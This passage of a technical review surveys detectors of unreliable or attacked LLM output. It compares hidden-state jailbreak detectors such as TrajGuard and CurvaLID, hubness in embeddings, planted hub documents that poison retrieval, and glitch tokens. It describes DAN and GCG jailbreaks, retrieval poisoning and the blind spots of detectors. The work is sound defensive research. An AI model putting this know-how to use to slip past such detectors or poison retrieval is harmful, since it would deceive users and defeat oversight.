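SelfDefend caught the most attacks but flagged more than half of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In the SALLIE tests, two language models used as judges flagged no harmless text prompts. The judges and their instructions differed between the tests, but so did the harmless prompts, and those in the SALLIE tests weren't chosen for sounding harmful. A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's question about poisons.

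MTK raised fewer false alarms on the harmful-sounding prompts than on ordinary ones, perhaps because the harmful-sounding ones resembled prompts it had stored. They came from OR-Bench, as did a quarter of MTK's stored harmless prompts. Most of the other detectors still did worse after the extra training gave them similar examples, so MTK's advantage may well be real. But its 2% false-alarm rate might not hold for harmful-sounding prompts from another source.

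Even 5% is a lot of false alarms if attacks are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 prompts were jailbreaks, MTK would catch nine or ten of them and flag about 500 harmless prompts. With Phi-3.5, SALLIE would catch about six and flag about 50.

### Watching the reply instead of the prompt

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, argue that a well-disguised prompt may not look harmful at all, but that the disguise has to fall away once the model starts explaining how to do something harmful. They therefore monitor the hidden states of the reply as the model writes it:

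1. Run 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions through the model in advance. At eight selected layers, compute the centre and covariance of each group.
2. For each new token of a reply, subtract the squared Mahalanobis distance to the malicious group from the distance to the benign group. A positive result means that the token's hidden state is closer to the malicious group.
3. Smooth the result over the last eight tokens, average it over the layers and blend it with earlier scores.
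4. If the score exceeds a threshold for three tokens in a row, pause and have a language model judge whether the prompt and the reply so far are unsafe. Stop the reply if they are. Otherwise reset the score and continue.

Apart from the smoothing and the judge, this is the same contrast of two Mahalanobis distances that PALE used for true and false answers.

At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the hidden states often overlapped with those of benign prompts. They moved towards the malicious group as the reply went on, which happened almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. This fits MTK's account, in which a jailbreak prompt ends up near harmless prompts in the deepest layers. It also suggests that a detector reading only the end of the prompt will miss some attacks.

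Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard on four models and 12 types of attack, using 100 harmful requests. They report an average defence rate of 95%, with false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts and an added delay of 5.2 milliseconds per token. The harmless prompts were 200 ordinary instructions and 250 XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are safe. If the false-alarm rate covers all 450, there were at most six false alarms, so TrajGuard flagged no more than about 2.4% of the XSTest questions.

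These figures describe the geometric score and the language-model judge together. The judge can overrule a false alarm from the score, so the low false-alarm rate doesn't show that geometry alone can separate harmful questions from harmless ones that sound harmful. In this design, the geometric score mainly saves computation by determining when to run the judge.

The comparison with guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, also favoured TrajGuard. Liu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard to filter only prompts, while TrajGuard had access to part of the reply. They cite evidence that a guard model catches many more disguised attacks when it also checks the reply, so some of TrajGuard's lead may come from having more text to check.

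### Is an attack present, or will it succeed?

A prompt that is easy to detect as an attack can still fail. In the CurvaLID study, 41% of the DAN prompts succeeded against the model Vicuna-7B when there was no defence, compared with 95% of the GCG prompts. CurvaLID flagged all of them, which is right for a filter meant to block attacks but doesn't help predict which DAN prompts would have worked. Because CurvaLID doesn't use any information from the target model, it also can't explain why the same prompt works on one model and fails on another.

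The studies differ in what they compare, which determines what their results can show:

| Study | Groups it compares | What the detector reads | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yung and colleagues (CurvaLID) | Adversarial and harmless prompts | The prompt, without the target model | An attack is present |
| Azov and colleagues (SALLIE and RCS) | Malicious and harmless inputs | Hidden states at the end of the prompt | An attack is present |
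| *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | Hidden states at the end of the prompt | An attack is present |
| Liu and colleagues (TrajGuard) | Attacks and harmless prompts, with harmful replies counted | Hidden states during the reply | A harmful reply may be under way |

Scores on fixed sets of attacks also overstate how well a detector would protect against attackers who adapt to it. In the tests, these detectors protected only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to the largest current models.

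Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, give a good reason to distinguish the presence of a jailbreak prompt from its success. They stacked the hidden states of many prompts into a three-dimensional array, with axes for prompts, token positions and hidden-state coordinates. They then decomposed the array into a small number of recurring patterns and trained a classifier on how strongly each prompt showed each pattern. Jailbreaks and benign prompts formed clearly separate groups. But the models included base versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-J, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the separation must come at least partly from the text itself.

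In the same study, Kadali and Papalexakis tried to connect the patterns to the output. They skipped the layers that responded most strongly to jailbreaks in a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed. This blocked 78% of the jailbreak attempts and left the response to 94% of benign prompts intact. The layers seem to matter for producing harmful replies, but the experiment doesn't show that the patterns can predict which attacks a model that still has its safety training would resist. The researchers also warn that a layer can reveal a jailbreak without causing it.

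TrajGuard comes closer to detecting successful jailbreaks, because a reply that drifts towards the malicious group is more likely to be harmful. But by then the model has already started to answer. The reported defence rate also doesn't measure prediction directly. The description of the metric suggests that it is the share of attacks that produced no harmful reply, which would include attacks the model would have refused without TrajGuard.

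Xu ran the most direct test, comparing harmful requests that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct accepted with those it refused. The requests carried attack strings similar to those of GCG. For each request, Xu averaged the hidden states of the first eight tokens of the reply and looked for the nearest neighbours among earlier accepted and refused requests. The two groups were most distinct at layer 9, where the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.275. If the ratio has its usual meaning, the gap between the groups was only about a quarter as large as the spread within them.

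This separation is much weaker than most of those reported between attacks and harmless prompts, even though the first eight tokens of a reply often show whether it is a refusal. Predicting an attack's success from the prompt alone is probably harder. To test whether it is possible, researchers would need many prompts made with the same attack, each labelled by whether the model complied, so that neither the attack's style nor its length revealed the outcome.

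## Are hubs a sign of unreliable output?

Hubs are near neighbours of very many other points, and antihubs are near neighbours of few or none. Both could plausibly be linked to unreliable output. A hub often has little in common with the points it neighbours, so a system that relies on neighbours may copy wrong information from it. *scikit-hubness* (2019) notes that hubs have caused odd suggestions in music recommendation. An antihub lies far from everything else, so it may be the kind of unfamiliar input that a model handles badly. A detector might therefore need to flag hubs, antihubs or both.

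### Hubs that spread wrong labels

In tests on ordinary classification data, Radovanović and colleagues call a $k$-occurrence "bad" if the two points have different labels. Suppose a stored harmless prompt is among the ten nearest neighbours of 200 other prompts, and 150 of those are jailbreaks. It then has 200 $k$-occurrences, of which 150 are bad. In a detector that lets neighbours vote, as SALLIE does, it would cast 150 wrong votes.

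To see whether such hubs do damage, Radovanović and colleagues gave each point a voting weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{BN_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $BN_k$ is the point's number of bad occurrences, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over all points. A point two standard deviations above the mean has only 14% of the vote of an average point. The weighting improved nearest-neighbour classification on the six datasets they show.

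But strong hubness alone doesn't make neighbours more likely to come from the wrong class. Across 50 datasets, the share of neighbours from a different class was unrelated to the skewness in how often each point appeared as a neighbour. It rose with how often points from different classes shared a cluster, with a rank correlation of 0.85. High intrinsic dimension concentrated these mismatches on the hubs. If true and false answers lie in the same clusters, hubness may make a few stored answers responsible for many of a detector's mistakes.

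### Antihubs as outliers

Other work treats a low count as a sign that a point is unusual. *Reverse Nearest Neighbors in Unsupervised Distance-Based Outlier Detection* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2015) tested outlier scores based on antihubs, the points with low counts, alongside the distance to the $k$-th neighbour and other standard methods. It shows that outlier scores can differ more in high dimensions, and it connects the highest scores with antihubs. Many researchers had assumed that all points look about equally unusual in high dimensions, because all distances become similar.

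That supports flagging low counts, but a hidden state could also be an antihub just because the space has many dimensions. In their earlier paper, Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 points at random from a uniform distribution and measured each one's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. The gap between the largest and smallest distances grew with the number of dimensions, so some points looked like outliers even though they all came from the same distribution.

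The count is also a coarse score. *CFOF* (2019) points out that when a few hubs take most of the neighbour places, the great majority of points have very low counts and tie as outliers. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2024) compared 33 outlier detectors on 52 tabular datasets, leaving out a few on which nearly every method was close to guessing. ODIN, which flags points with low counts, had an average AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.745 for the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. On the 17 datasets that suited detectors of local outliers, ODIN did better but still scored lower, at 0.646 compared with 0.722. Most of these datasets had fewer than 100 columns. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so ties could well be a bigger problem there.

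Radovanović and colleagues also found, from errors early in the training of AdaBoost (a method that combines many simple classifiers), that hubs and antihubs were both harder to classify than ordinary points. Hubs seemed to cause more of the errors.

### Hubs among a model's predictions

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three collections, Bookcorpus (books), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) and Pile10k (mixed text). They represented each passage, or context, by its last token's hidden state at the last layer, and each vocabulary item by its row in the output matrix ($W$ in this report's first equation). They counted a point as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others.

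To predict the next token, a model compares the context with every vocabulary item. Nielsen and colleagues turned this comparison into a distance by subtracting each token's probability from 1, so a context's ten nearest neighbours are its ten most probable next tokens. They also compared contexts with one another and vocabulary items with one another. The model doesn't make these comparisons when it predicts, but researchers often do when they study it.

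| Points compared | Distance | Skewness of the counts | Typical hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts with vocabulary items | 1 minus the probability | 41 to 90 | "the", "and", commas, line breaks |
| Contexts with contexts | Euclidean | 3 to 43 | Passages unrelated to their neighbours |
| Vocabulary items with each other | Euclidean | 28 to 134 | Runs of spaces, stray symbols, word fragments |

All three comparisons produced hubs, and some of the strongest were in the predictions. When Pythia predicted the next token on Pile10k, 540 tokens were hubs, each appearing in an average of 598 top-ten lists. They filled about 65% of the 500,000 places in those lists, although they make up only about 1% of the vocabulary.

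These hubs were common tokens. In every model, a hub's count had a rank correlation of at least 0.63 with the token's frequency in the dataset the contexts came from. The hubs also changed with the kind of text. Pythia's counts on Pile10k had a correlation of 0.71 with token frequencies in Pile10k, but only 0.25 with those in Bookcorpus.

The models were right more often when their top prediction was a hub than when it wasn't, by 5 to 11 percentage points, in all 15 combinations of model and collection. On Pile10k, for example, Pythia got the next token right 39% of the time when it predicted a hub and 28% of the time when it didn't. If the hubs were errors, the models should have been wrong more often when they predicted one.

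Nielsen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for thinking that these hubs are not a side effect of high dimension. Harmful hubs typically arise when all distances become nearly equal, so that the variance of the distance $d$ shrinks towards zero relative to its squared mean. With $v$ vocabulary items, that ratio is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\mathbb{E}[d]^2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac1v\sum_{j=1}^{v}\left(p(y_j\mid x)-\frac1v\right)^2\right]}{\left(1-\frac1v\right)^2}$$

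The ratio does not depend on the number of dimensions, so it goes to zero only if the model gives every token the same probability. But the ratio is always small, because nearly all tokens have a probability close to zero and therefore a distance close to 1. With $v$ tokens, it can never exceed $1/(v-1)$, which is 0.00002 for 50,000 tokens. The frequencies and accuracies are better evidence that the hubs are harmless.

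These results are not evidence that hubs are more truthful, though. Accuracy here means correctly guessing the next token of an existing text, and a comma is easier to guess than a name. The tokens that make an answer such as "James Coburn" true or false are probably not hubs. A detector that treated hubs as reliable might mostly be picking out punctuation and words such as "the". The model's confidence may also account for the difference in accuracy, since Nielsen and colleagues did not compare hubs and non-hubs predicted with equal confidence.

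### Where harmful hubs do appear

The comparison between contexts matters more for the detectors in earlier sections, because LID, SALLIE and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics all look for neighbours among last-token hidden states. In this comparison, Nielsen and colleagues did find harmful hubs. Pythia's five largest hubs on Pile10k included two fragments of arithmetic exercises and a passage full of academic citations, and hubs tended to be neighbours of passages with quite different meanings. The severity varied between models, with a skewness on Pile10k of 3.6 for OLMo, 4.1 for Llama and 43.3 for Mistral.

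Nielsen and colleagues judged the mismatch by reading examples. Some of these neighbours may be less arbitrary than they look. The model uses the last hidden state to predict the next token, so two passages on different subjects could be close because the same word comes next. The measurements also cover only the last layer, whereas many detectors use earlier ones.

The hubs among vocabulary items were mostly junk tokens, and how often they appeared as nearest neighbors had no clear relation to their frequency in text. Most of Pythia's hubs never occurred in Pile10k, so some may be tokens that the model rarely saw in training.

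Nielsen and Hansen measured how much harm such hubs can do in sentence embeddings. They classified texts by the labels of their nearest neighbours, before and after reducing hubness in two steps. First, they replaced each coordinate's values with values from a normal distribution, keeping their order, and scaled every vector to length 1. Then they applied mutual proximity, which treats two texts as close only if each is close to the other compared with the rest of the data.

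| Pretrained model | Skewness, newsgroups | Error, newsgroups | Error, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-distilbert | 7.6 → 1.9 | 31.8% → 28.9% | 8.1% → 7.9% |
| all-mpnet-base | 11.5 → 2.0 | 29.5% → 27.2% | 8.2% → 8.2% |

On the newsgroup posts, the error rate fell by a relative 7 to 9% across four models. The error rate hardly changed on news articles and Yahoo Answers questions, where the skewness was already only about 2. The blank newsgroup texts were also no longer extreme, with counts between 4 and 17.

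So hubs cause some mistakes, but removing most of the hubness left more than nine-tenths of the errors. The improvement may not come entirely from having fewer hubs because, as Nielsen and Hansen note, their first step also stops a few coordinates with unusually large values from dominating the comparison. A developer whose detector relies on neighbours could try the same correction, though a gain seems likely only if the skewness is well above 2 or 3.

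### Hub documents in retrieval systems

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers, the system turns the question into a vector, finds the stored documents with the nearest vectors and adds them to the prompt. If the search returns a hub document unrelated to the question, the model may give a false answer even though the question was ordinary.

How common this is depends on how the system computes its vectors. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 web passages and recorded which passages appeared in the top ten results. With one method of condensing a passage into a vector, 97.45% of the passages never appeared. Some had to be left out because the queries had only 69,800 places to fill, but filling those places at random would have left out only about half. The method that *HypRAG* proposes had about a quarter of the skewness of ordinary averaging.

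Hubs can also be much less extreme. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, studied 100,000 financial and biomedical documents and treated the 1% with the highest counts as natural hubs. A typical hub would enter the top ten for about 6 of 5,571 test queries, or roughly one in a thousand, which is about ten times the average.

Pathak and Sharma wanted a filter that would keep planted hubs out of the store, so they flagged any document that would enter the top ten for about four or more of the test queries. The filter caught every planted hub in the main test. It flagged only 1.2% of random documents and 1.1% of general overviews and definitions, which might be expected to match many questions. But it also flagged 86% of the natural hubs, and 94% in a second collection of general web text. These rates are high partly because they chose the natural hubs by a similar count.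 They conclude that the count can't distinguish a planted hub from a natural one, and that a reviewer would have to check where the document came from. A natural hub might simply be a useful document that answers several related questions.

Planted hubs can have a far larger effect. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on searching for images by caption, in which one planted item was the top result for over 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. The paper's detector, which relies mainly on how often the search returns each item, found 90% of planted hubs when it could flag 0.2% of the collection, and all of them when it could flag 0.4%. Flagging 0.4% of a store of 100,000 documents would produce 400 alerts to review.

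These figures measure what the search returns, not whether the final answer is wrong. Habler and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which a single crafted document made Microsoft 365 Copilot confidently state false facts. Bad material in the prompt can therefore produce a false answer, but it is unclear how often a natural hub does so.

### The missing experiment

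There appears to be no published test of whether the $k$-occurrence of a hidden state predicts a false answer or a successful jailbreak. The experiment would take fairly little work, because researchers could reuse existing question sets and stored answers. They would record the last-token hidden states of several thousand answers at several layers and remove duplicates. They would then compute each new answer's $k$-occurrence among the stored answers. A judge model, checked against human ratings, would label the new answers as true or false. For jailbreaks, researchers could use the same-attack prompts proposed at the end of the last section.

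AUROC alone could miss a real effect. If hubs and antihubs both fail more often than ordinary points, as in the AdaBoost test, the count could have an AUROC of about 0.5 and still be informative. Researchers should therefore report the failure rate at each level of the count. They should also compare the count with the distance to the $k$-th neighbour and the answer's length and surprisal.

The results of Bouman and colleagues suggest that plain distance would be a better signal than low counts. What high counts indicate is harder to predict, because a hub can lie in either a dense or a sparse region. A model may give similar stock answers when it doesn't know something, and the hidden states of those answers might then lie near the centre of the data and become hubs.

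## Do irregular token embeddings cause failures?

Most of the scores so far describe hidden states, which depend on the surrounding text. A token embedding is the same in every prompt, so a developer can examine the whole vocabulary once, before anyone uses the model. Researchers have found tokens whose neighborhoods in embedding space have an unusual shape, but haven't shown that these tokens lead to bad answers. Separately, they have found "glitch tokens" that reliably make models fail, and can often repair them.

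### Testing the shape of the vocabulary

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether a model's token embeddings lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions everywhere. Like estimators of local intrinsic dimension, the test measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

1. Compute the distance between every pair of token embeddings.
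2. For each token, count how many others lie within a radius $r$, and repeat for many values of $r$.
3. Plot the count against the radius, both on logarithmic scales. The slope is the dimension. If doubling the radius raises the count from 10 to 80, for example, the slope is 3.
4. Look for a radius at which the slope changes. If a smooth surface would produce so large a change less than once in 1,000 times, reject the manifold hypothesis for that token.

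The slope can fall simply because a shape is narrow. On a long, narrow strip of paper, the count of points inside a small circle quadruples when its radius doubles, but once the circle is wider than the strip, the count only doubles, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. Robinson and colleagues therefore also test a looser hypothesis, the fibre bundle, which allows the slope to fall but not to rise as the radius grows. The slope would rise at a point on a thread that leads into a solid ball, because the count grows slowly along the thread and then quickly inside the ball.

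| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens rejecting the manifold | Tokens rejecting the bundle, small radius | Tokens rejecting the bundle, larger radius | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

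The estimated dimension also varies widely within each model. At small radii in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have a dimension of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more. A single smooth surface would not produce such a wide spread, although some of the estimates are doubtful. Llemma's median of 4,096 equals the number of entries in its embedding vectors, which suggests the estimate reached its maximum possible value.

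The test classified 195 of the 164,543 tokens in the table as irregular. The paper states that its p-values account for multiple testing, but if that correction doesn't cover the number of tokens tested, most of these results could be due to chance. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would reject about 165 tokens even if all of them were regular. Chance can't explain all 195, because 18 tokens have p-values below 0.00001, and one would expect only one or two that low.

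A rejection also doesn't prove that the surface is broken at that point. The test assumes the radius is small compared with the bends in the surface, and Robinson and colleagues set the maximum radius by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If they set it too high, a rejected token may just lie where a smooth surface curves sharply.

### Are the irregular tokens unusual words?

Many irregular tokens are ordinary words. The list for GPT-2 includes "Disney", "playground" and "donor", and the list for Llemma includes "though", "kind" and "slightly". Pythia's list includes "reasonable", "Austria", "secret" and "chairman", although Robinson and colleagues describe its irregular tokens as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings.

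They suggest that some irregularities come from words with several meanings. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder" can become "launder", which can refer to washing clothes or hiding the source of money. They also say, in support, that rejections of the fibre bundle are more common at larger radii. That is true of Llemma and Mistral, but GPT-2 has 12 at small radii and 7 at larger ones, so the total is higher at small radii.

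Llemma and Mistral provide a better check because they share a vocabulary. If multiple meanings caused the irregularities, the two models should tend to have the same irregular tokens, but no word appears in both lists. Robinson and colleagues conclude that each model's training affects its embeddings in a distinctive way. We would also expect this lack of overlap if many of the rejections occurred by chance.

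### Could an irregularity reach the output?

Robinson and colleagues argue that prompts containing irregular tokens will probably get less stable answers. They support this with a theorem about when the shape of the vocabulary carries over into the output. Suppose that all the token embeddings lie within a smooth surface of dimension $d$, that each embedding has $\ell$ coordinates, that the model reads $w$ tokens and that one collects $m$ tokens of its reply. The theorem requires

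$$\frac{2wd}{\ell}<m\le w$$

The left-hand condition requires the output to have more than twice as many coordinates ($m\ell$) as the input has dimensions ($wd$). The right-hand condition requires the reply to be no longer than the context. If both hold, then for nearly every possible transformer (the type of network used in these models), different inputs lead to different outputs, and the space of inputs keeps its shape, including any irregular points.

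For Mistral, with $d=48$ and $w=\ell=4{,}096$, the left-hand side is 96, so 97 output tokens are enough. Pythia needs 217. GPT-2 and Llemma don't meet the conditions. GPT-2 would need 1,038 tokens, slightly more than its context of 1,024, and Llemma would need 8,193 with a context of 4,096. With the dimensions measured at larger radii, all four models meet the conditions and need between 11 and 38 tokens.

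These calculations use the median dimension, which is too low. A surface that contains every token must have at least as many dimensions as the region around any one of them, and half the tokens have dimensions above the median. Mistral and Pythia would still pass with their upper-quartile dimensions, 220 and 235, but a quarter of their tokens have even higher dimensions.

Robinson and colleagues prove that the surrounding words can't smooth out an irregular token at every sequence length. If the sequences of some length formed a manifold, the sequences one token longer could not.

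Even where the theorem applies, it describes the shape of the output, not the size of any effect. A crease in the input remains in the output, but it may be far too slight to change which token the model picks. The theorem covers "nearly every possible transformer", which may not include the ones that training produces. Instability also usually means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, but a user can only replace one token with another, not change a token by an arbitrarily small amount.

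Robinson and colleagues leave the behavioural test to future work, and there appears to be no published follow-up. Researchers could run it without much difficulty by swapping a regular word for an irregular synonym of similar frequency in many questions and measuring how often the answer changes. Swaps between two regular words would serve as the control. A large effect would probably be easy to detect, since irregular words like "though" and "kind" appear often in ordinary prompts.

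### Tokens that models hardly saw in training

Glitch tokens were discovered through their effects on model output. In one example, OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 gives a sensible answer to a question about the game studio Nitrome. If the user deletes the space in "The Nitrome", the model reads "TheNitrome" as a single token and discusses curry dishes instead.

Such tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text than the model's training data. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the training data, it gets its own token, but the model has almost no examples from which to learn what the token stands for. For example, the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, has several long tokens that come from one document repeating a mock-Latin variable name.

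*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses a model's embeddings to find candidate glitch tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", and then checks them by prompting the model. The score used to find candidates depends on the model's design.

Most models have one table of vectors for input tokens and another for predicting tokens. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Updates counteract this for tokens that appear in the training text, but the input vectors of unused tokens shrink towards zero. The score is the length of the input vector.

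Other models use the same table for both purposes. Here, unused tokens don't shrink, because the model learns at every step not to predict them. That pushes all their vectors in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference vector $u$. The score for a token with vector $E_i$ is its cosine distance from the reference:

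$$1-\frac{E_i\cdot u}{\lVert E_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

In both cases, a low score is suspicious. Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens with the lowest scores and prompted the model to repeat each one in ways that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt.

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Hit rate |
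|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 637 | 53 | 8% |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| GPT-J-6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

The differences between models fit the explanation. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2. Pythia, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, has very few.

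The hit rate depends on the arbitrary 2% cut-off and on how many glitch tokens the model has, so a low rate doesn't mean the score works badly. To check what the cut-off misses, Land and Bartolo tested nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo, a model with public training data. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 candidates. About 18% of the candidates failed, compared with 0.03% of the other tokens. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.90 for telling glitch tokens from normal ones. The scores also correlated with how often each token had appeared in training, which ranged from never to billions of times.

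This is much stronger evidence than Robinson and colleagues have for their irregular tokens. The two methods also seem to find different tokens, since none of the examples that Land and Bartolo give for GPT-2 or Pythia, such as "InstoreAndOnline" and "FFIRMED", appears in the lists of irregular tokens.

Land and Bartolo's scores work because they are a good substitute for a token's frequency in training. A developer with the training data could count each token's occurrences directly, so the scores are most useful to people who can download a model's weights but not its training data.

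### Do glitch tokens have glitch tokens as neighbours?

Vector length and distance from a reference don't describe a neighbourhood. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, did look at neighbours, and found that glitch tokens cluster together in the embedding space. Their detector, GlitchHunter, uses this to avoid testing every token:

1. Link each token to its 50 nearest neighbours.
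2. Divide the resulting network into clusters.
3. Test a 5% sample from each cluster by asking the model to repeat, spell and measure the length of each token.
4. Keep the clusters whose samples contain enough failures, and repeat the process on those until nothing changes.

Across eight models, 99% of the tokens that GlitchHunter flagged were glitch tokens, and it found 63% of all glitch tokens. It took an average of 73 minutes, compared with 365 minutes for testing the whole vocabulary. The 63% figure may be off, because in the same evaluation, testing a random half of the vocabulary found only 39% of the glitch tokens, when it should have found about half.

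The clustering result is the closest this literature comes to showing that local embedding geometry predicts failure. Unused tokens tend to crowd together because they have shrunk towards the same point or drifted in the same direction, whereas the usual intuition is that failures occur in sparse regions. A density score that flags isolated points could therefore miss these tokens. The crowding also fits the earlier finding that the hubs among vocabulary items were mostly junk tokens.

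Other detectors use measurements of how the model processes a token. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier on the model's internal activity, including how strongly tokens attend to one another. In Llama 2, glitch and normal tokens differed most in the later layers, from about 19 to 31. The detector reached an average F1 of 0.86 on five models, but it needs labelled tokens from each. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searches for tokens that maximise the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, using gradients to choose which tokens to try. On ten models, it found glitch tokens more accurately and with fewer queries than existing methods. Its signal is the model's uncertainty, so geometry may not be the best detector even for glitch tokens.

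### How many glitch tokens are there?

The answer depends heavily on the test. These are the counts for versions of two models, each with a vocabulary of about 32,000:

| Study | What makes a token a glitch token | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in every repetition prompt | 20 | 53 |
| Li and colleagues (GlitchHunter) | Fails to repeat, spell or measure it | About 2,300 | About 1,000 |
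| Zhang and colleagues (GlitchProber) | Fails to repeat it exactly | 6,425 | – |
| Tang and colleagues (GlitchPatch, described below) | Fails to repeat, spell or measure it | – | 6,240 |

The looser tests flag many tokens that were clearly common in the model's training data. One glitch token for Vicuna-13B is "doesn", the start of "doesn't", because the model misspelled it when asked to put hyphens between the letters. Llama-2-13B changed the common German word "wurden" to "werden" when repeating it. A model receives each token as a single vector, so it can process a word's meaning correctly without being able to spell it. These are real errors, but they are weak evidence about whether the model would misinterpret the word in a sentence.

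### Repair as a test of cause

A link between an unusual embedding and a failure doesn't prove that the embedding causes the failure. Glitch tokens tend to be strange strings, such as usernames and scraps of code, and a model might handle those badly whatever their embeddings. Repairs can separate these explanations because they keep the text the same and change only how the model represents it.

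*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchEdit, which changes the embeddings of glitch tokens. In a comparison in the team's later paper, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), GlitchEdit mixed each glitch token's vector with those of up to ten normal neighbours and kept the change if the model then behaved better. *GlitchPatch* instead leaves the model unchanged and spells the same string with other tokens. In its example, a model misread the single token "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a game about building forts, but answered correctly when it received the same letters as several normal tokens.

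Deleting the tokenizer's rule for making a glitch token can break longer words that depend on that rule. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also breaks "Infrastructure", which had worked. When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules for all glitch tokens in two models, they fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in one and 41% in the other, but broke so many normal tokens that the total number of glitch tokens rose. GlitchPatch instead tests up to eight ways to split each glitch token in advance, stores the best split that passes further checks, and substitutes it only where that token appears.

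Averaged over ten models, the share of glitch tokens that each method fixed was:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations in the later layers | 25% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58% |
| GlitchCleaner | Extra weights that switch on for glitch tokens | 71% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens used to spell the string | 85% |

The older methods did better in their own tests. Zhang and colleagues report a repair rate of 50% for GlitchProber, and Fan, Li and Li (2026) report 87% in *GlitchCleaner*. The tests used different models, so GlitchCleaner and GlitchPatch are hard to rank with confidence.

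Changing a glitch token's representation can fix the failure, which matters more for the question of cause than the ranking does. GlitchPatch's 85% partly reflects a search for splits that happen to work, although the final tests used new prompts. But splitting each glitch token into the two pieces it was built from, with no search, fixed 38% to 44% on three models. So for many glitch tokens, the token's own representation causes the failure. Nobody has done a similar experiment on the irregular tokens identified by Robinson and colleagues.

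### How much does this explain?

Glitch tokens can cause mistakes in real tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested them in questions about named entities, in copying, and in completing names in code. GlitchPatch, a repair method, raised accuracy from 45% to 68%. It had a smaller effect on the text that follows a glitch token, lowering the model's average surprisal over the next 32 tokens by 3.8%.

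Ordinary users may rarely notice these failures. Glitch tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's strict test, and their share of real text should be far smaller because they hardly occurred in training. Li and colleagues report a much higher share, about 2% of all tokens in two large collections of ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, if the tokens were spread evenly, 87% of 100-token prompts would contain at least one. Models don't break down on most prompts of that length, so the tokens Li and colleagues counted must usually be harmless in context.

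*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes strange replies from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to a short, unfinished prompt made of common words. It attributes them to the model trying to continue the prompt, not to a rare token. The post therefore doesn't support Tang and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that glitch tokens persist in this current model.

Most false answers involve only familiar tokens. When Llama 2 named John Cusack instead of James Coburn as the star of the Flint films, neither the question nor the answer contained a rare string. Because a token's embedding is the same in every prompt, a score based on it would be the same for "John Cusack" when that answer is correct. Such a score can flag parts of a prompt that a model may process incorrectly, but it can't show whether the model has learned the answer.

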